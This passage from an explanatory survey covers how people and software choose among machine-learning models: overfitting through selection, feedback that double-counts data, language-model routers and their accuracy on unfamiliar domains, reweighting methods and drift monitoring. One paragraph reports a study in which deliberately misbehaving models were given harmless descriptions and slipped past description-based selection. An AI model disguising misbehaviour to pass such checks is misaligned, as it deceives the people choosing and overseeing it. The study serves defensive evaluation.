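Real models usually share training data and many of their mistakes, which weakens the effect. If all 50 made exactly the same mistakes, they would all get the same score, and the chance of seeing 95% or more would be 7%, the same as for a single model.

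The person can check for an inflated score by labeling 20 fresh examples and testing only the chosen model on them. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, it has only a 7% chance of scoring 95% or higher again. Each batch of labels works for only one such test. Someone who rejects the chosen model and tries the runners-up one after another on the same 20 examples is again selecting partly for luck.

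### Feedback that repeats the data

People can also make a model overfit without labelling anything, by passing back to it what it has just shown them. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) tested this in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, with a model that predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews of kitchen products. The model used 824 words and phrases but had only 500 reviews to learn from, so it easily picked up noise. After exclusions, 45 participants used sliders to judge how likely each of 70 keywords was to be relevant. The sliders started at zero for 23 participants and at the model's own estimates for the other 22.

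For the keyword "buy this", the model estimated a 70% chance of relevance, and people who saw that estimate answered 77% on average. If the model treats their answer as independent evidence, it multiplies its own odds of 2.3 to 1 by their odds of 3.3 to 1 and gets about 89%. This counts the training data twice, because the 77% already includes the model's 70%. Daee and colleagues divided the participant's odds by the displayed odds, which leaves what the participant added, about 1.4 to 1. Multiplying the model's odds by this gives 77%, matching the participants' average answer.

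Average squared error on new reviews was 1.835 without feedback, 1.749 with feedback from people who had not seen the estimates, and 1.744 with feedback from people who had. Correcting for the double counting reduced the error to 1.705, and the correction helped for all 22 participants. Human feedback therefore still reduced error in this study, but reinforcing noise lost about 30% of the possible gain.

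The participants judged words and did not choose between models, so the size of the loss may not carry over to model selection, but the mechanism probably does. A manager who says a model "looks right" for the new site after seeing that it scored 96% in validation may be repeating that score. Daee and colleagues similarly point out that when someone adjusts a model after seeing validation results, the validation set becomes another training set. Asking the manager to describe the new site before seeing any scores would keep their knowledge of the site separate from the validation results.

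### After the choice, the inputs can change

A correct choice of model can become wrong when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose model P is 95% accurate in region A and 60% in region B, while model Q is 60% accurate in A and 95% in B. A person who knows that 80% of the inputs come from A rightly picks P. If 80% later come from B instead, P is 21 points less accurate than Q. The table compares always using P with two ways of using both models: tossing a coin for each input, and using a detector that identifies the input's region correctly 90% of the time and sends the input to the model that is stronger there.

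| Inputs | P for everything | Q for everything | Coin toss | Region detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% from A | 88% | 67% | 77.5% | 91.5% |
| 80% from B | 67% | 88% | 77.5% | 91.5% |
| An opponent sends only the region where the system is weaker | 60% | 60% | 77.5% | 91.5% |

An opponent who learns which model is in use can hold its accuracy at 60% by sending inputs from its weak region, and replacing P with Q only changes which region that is. Choosing the model by coin toss removes the weak region but gives up some accuracy. The detector does better than either model alone until the opponent finds inputs from B that the detector misclassifies as A. P answers those inputs, and its accuracy on them is again 60%.

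Another safeguard is to run both models on every input. If there are two possible answers and the models err independently, both are wrong on $0.05 \times 0.40 = 2\%$ of inputs in either region, and they disagree on 41%. An organisation that sends every disagreement to a person would cut its unnoticed errors to 2% of inputs, but the person would have to handle about two inputs in five. An opponent who can repeat one successful input, as Goodfellow described, needs to find only one input in that 2%. If the models rely on the same shortcut, both will be wrong on more than 2% of inputs.

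An attacker might also supply one of the candidate models. Cao and colleagues added models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave to a pool of ten, and gave them descriptions as harmless as those of the other models. Methods that chose by description picked well-behaved models about as often as random choice would. The method that best avoided the misbehaving models had a language model interview each candidate over several turns. People who choose a model from its published description are probably just as vulnerable.

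### Choosing a model for each input

A person can't route thousands of inputs by hand, but software can, without any labels from the deployment setting. In the method by Chen and colleagues, developers start with several models, some that rely on shortcuts and some trained to avoid them. They use source data to make the models' confidence scores comparable, group the new inputs into clusters of about 50 similar ones, and assign each cluster to the model with the highest average confidence on it. They average over clusters because confidence on a single input is noisy.

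Chen and colleagues tested this on four datasets, using three models for two of them and fewer for the others. For each group of inputs, such as water birds on land, they compared every method with the best of the models for that group. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell short on average. JTT trains a second time with extra weight on examples that a first model got wrong, and LISA trains on blends of examples.

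| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.9 | 16.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| JTT | 2.5 | 9.9 | 1.4 | not tested |
| LISA | 5.9 | 6.0 | not tested | 3.2 |
| Average of the models' outputs | 2.8 | 7.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Most confident model for each cluster | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

A person who knew which group the inputs came from and always picked the best model for that group would have a shortfall of zero. The automatic method came within 1.5 points of that on the three image datasets. Averaging the models' outputs, the simplest kind of ensemble, beat the automatic method only on MultiNLI, a text dataset on which clustering did not bring similar groups together. Averaging the models' weights instead reduced accuracy to 50% on Waterbirds and CelebA.

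The result is surprising because Yu and colleagues found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on CelebA. The pool of candidate models may explain the difference. The method needs only one model that recognises the hair itself and is more confident about blond men than the models that go by gender. If every candidate relies on gender, the method has no better model to pick, and Chen and colleagues say that it brings no improvement when the models are alike. They also took the training settings for JTT and LISA from earlier papers, and they note that researchers in this area often tune such settings on labelled target data. Some of the human effort may therefore have gone into the pool before the experiment began.

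They advise against using the method when a shortcut corresponds to a protected attribute such as race or gender, because confidence would then determine when the shortcut is used.

### Selectors that learn from past results

Routers for language models learn from records of which model answered which prompt correctly, and those records may not apply in a new domain. *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) presents a router for 20 language models, tested on 15 datasets. The router describes each prompt by the answers to 16 questions, such as how much exactness the task requires, and predicts each model's score from them. On new prompts from familiar datasets, it was 72.6% accurate, compared with 69.2% for the best single model. When the researchers left out one dataset at a time, its accuracy on that dataset averaged 67.0%. When they left out a whole domain, such as mathematics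 or code, it averaged 65.7%. Four other ways of describing the prompts gave 65.4% to 67.3% in the same domain test.

The router therefore did worse in unfamiliar domains than a single model used for everything. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since the single model was the best across all datasets, including those the router had not seen.

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, removed this advantage by choosing the single model from the training data only. They scored each answer by its quality $r$ minus its cost $c$ times a penalty $\lambda$,

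$$u_\lambda = r - \lambda c ,$$

and averaged the result over 13 values of $\lambda$. They held out one task family at a time from two collections of prompts, RouterBench and SPROUT.

| Selection rule | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| Model that did best on the 100 prompts closest in meaning | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Same rule, with closeness measured inside a language model | 0.701 | 0.773 |
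| Weighted average over familiar task families, measured inside a language model | 0.716 | 0.777 |

The second rule failed because the prompts closest in meaning were often a poor guide to which model would do well. When a prompt's own family was missing, most of its 100 neighbours came from a single other family with a similar topic or format. Measuring closeness by a language model's internal state found many more neighbours with the same answer format, such as multiple choice, but this explains only part of the gain.

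But at $\lambda = 0$, where only quality counts, no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar tasks, so the benefit of routing in these tests was lower cost. The models in both collections are also several generations old.

The loss from a smaller shift can be modest. In *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), routers trained on science and technology questions were 0.4 to 5.7 points less accurate on humanities and social science questions than the same routers trained on a full mix. The router that was most accurate after training on the full mix (91.3%) lost the most.

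Cao and colleagues tested learned selectors on two domains not used to build them: a safety benchmark and GPQA-Diamond, a four-option science test. One selector was a language model fine-tuned to predict a team's score. The others picked models that differed in which questions they got right or in how they wrote. Software then either routed each question to one of the four chosen models or blended their answers.

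| Selector | Safety, routing | Safety, blending | Science, routing | Science, blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random team | 44.3% | 26.1% | 22.4% | 26.9% |
| Predicted team score | 48.6% | 33.1% | 28.3% | 34.3% |
| Different patterns of right answers | 38.6% | 29.7% | 19.2% | 33.3% |
| Different writing habits | 45.3% | 25.1% | 17.2% | 40.4% |

The selector that predicted team scores beat a random team in all four settings, even though its training data came from a different pool of models, while the other two selectors fell below random in some settings. The science scores have margins of error of about nine points either way, and guessing would score 25%, so the team's 28.3% is weak evidence that it could answer the questions at all.

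*FlexRouter* (2026) gives a more favourable result for a router that picks ten models for each prompt. With a large pool of models, its success rate was at least as high on unseen tasks (99.5% to 99.6%) as on familiar ones (98.5% to 99.2%). With a medium-sized pool, one version's success rate fell from 90.6% on familiar tasks to 84.9% on unseen ones. Picking ten models is easier than picking one, because it leaves a person or another program to choose among the answers.

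Even on familiar data, routers tend to miss strengths that few models have. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) includes 410 questions that at most three of the models answered correctly, and two leading routers got only 24.6% and 23.2% of them right. Someone who knows that a particular model is good at an unusual task could help in such cases. CUPID, which learns a user's preferences from paired comparisons, is one way to collect such knowledge.

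### Spending the effort on training instead

The labels a person uses to choose a model could also help train a better one. *AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, then gave it a mixture of ordinary pictures, damaged pictures and pictures of things outside its ten classes. Retraining with a few hundred human labels from this mixture gave 90.00% accuracy on damaged pictures, compared with 84.95% for a method that used the same mixture without labels. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 94%.

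The benefit depended on which pictures people labelled. In one test with 500 labels, labelling the pictures that looked most unusual gave 85.4% accuracy on damaged pictures. Most of the labels (413) went to things outside the ten classes, which helped the classifier little with damage. Bai and colleagues instead ordered pictures by how unusual they looked, searched for the point where those outside the classes start to outnumber the rest, and labelled pictures on both sides of it. This raised accuracy to 88.8%.

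A person can also use known failures to find more training data. In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) found that their classifier got 1,031 of 1,600 labelled pictures from 160 difficult ImageNet classes wrong. For each mistake, software retrieved 46 similar pictures from a pool of about 950,000 gathered from the photo site Flickr, using the search terms as rough labels. Retraining with these raised accuracy on other pictures from the 160 classes from 56.9% to 63.9%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen pictures from the pool gave 58.8%. Adding the whole pool gave 53.8%, and it cut accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test for those classes by 13.7 points because so many of the rough labels were wrong.

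They also report that the retrained classifier got 29.6% right on a separate set of pictures that the original had misclassified. The original scored 0% on this set by construction, and part of the increase could come from training again, since two copies of a network make different mistakes. The seven-point rise on all the pictures is better evidence of improvement.

Reweighting needs less new data. GroupDRO trains on the loss of whichever group is currently worst,

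$$\min_\theta\ \max_r\ \bar{\ell}_r(\theta) ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\bar{\ell}_r$ is the average loss in region $r$. In the example from the section on overfitting, GroupDRO would reject the adjustment that helped A at B's expense, as long as B was the worst group. The same approach produced the large worst-group gain on CelebA in that section. It requires a group label for every training example, and it protects only the groups that someone thought to name.

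*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes deep feature reweighting, a method that needs less computation. Developers train a network normally, then refit only its last layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut does not hold. For a cow and camel classifier, this could be a few dozen pictures of each animal on each kind of ground. The refitted layer can then rely on the animal's shape, if the earlier layers still encode it. On large ImageNet models, the refitting takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

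*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes that the small retraining set must be balanced across groups, so someone has to know what the shortcut is. The network may also have lost the useful feature by the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, refitted a classifier on features selected from all the layers and reported significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

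Few experiments compare selection and training using the same labels. The ones described in the section on labelling favoured selecting existing models when there were very few labels, and further training as the number of labels increased. A person with ten labels should therefore probably choose or reweight existing models, while a person with several hundred should consider training. Many users of commercial language models can't retrain them, so choosing may be their only option.

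### Noticing when accuracy has dropped

Whichever method a team uses, it needs to know when the deployed model has stopped working. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, estimate this from unlabelled inputs. On labelled source data, they train a small model to predict whether the classifier's answer is right, using 12 signals such as its highest confidence and the gap between its top two answers. They apply this predictor to the original test data and to the new inputs, and compare the average predicted accuracies, $\mu_{\text{source}}$ and $\mu_{\text{target}}$. The starting assumption is the pessimistic one,

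$$H_0:\ \mu_{\text{target}} < \mu_{\text{source}} - m ,$$

which means that accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin $m$. The filter labels the classifier suitable only if the data are strong enough to reject this, and otherwise returns "inconclusive".

Pouget and colleagues ran about 29,000 tests on satellite photographs that differed in time and place, with $m$ set to zero. In the 8,400 tests where accuracy had dropped by more than three points, the filter never approved the classifier. It sometimes withheld approval when accuracy had risen slightly, which is a safer mistake than approving a classifier whose accuracy has dropped.

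The predictor can be wrong about the new inputs, so Pouget and colleagues suggest checking it on a small labelled sample from the user. If it overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the test data and 4 points on the user's data, a margin of 5 points should shrink to $5 + 1 - 4 = 2$. They did not apply this correction in their main tests.

The filter covers only covariate shift, so it would have missed the problem with the online retailer's discount emails, where the right answers changed. It is designed for settings where nobody is trying to deceive it, and it tracks average accuracy, which can hide low accuracy on some kinds of input. Because its signals come from the classifier's own confidence, it would probably approve the background classifier for the farm where that classifier scores 50%.

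Labeling a few randomly chosen inputs at regular intervals would cover some of these cases. Suppose a person labels 20 deployment inputs a month and raises an alarm if the model gets 14 or fewer right. A model that stays 90% accurate would set off a false alarm in about 1% of months, and one that has fallen to 60% would set off an alarm in 87% of months. This works only if the right answers arrive soon, as they would for the farmer but not for the retailer.
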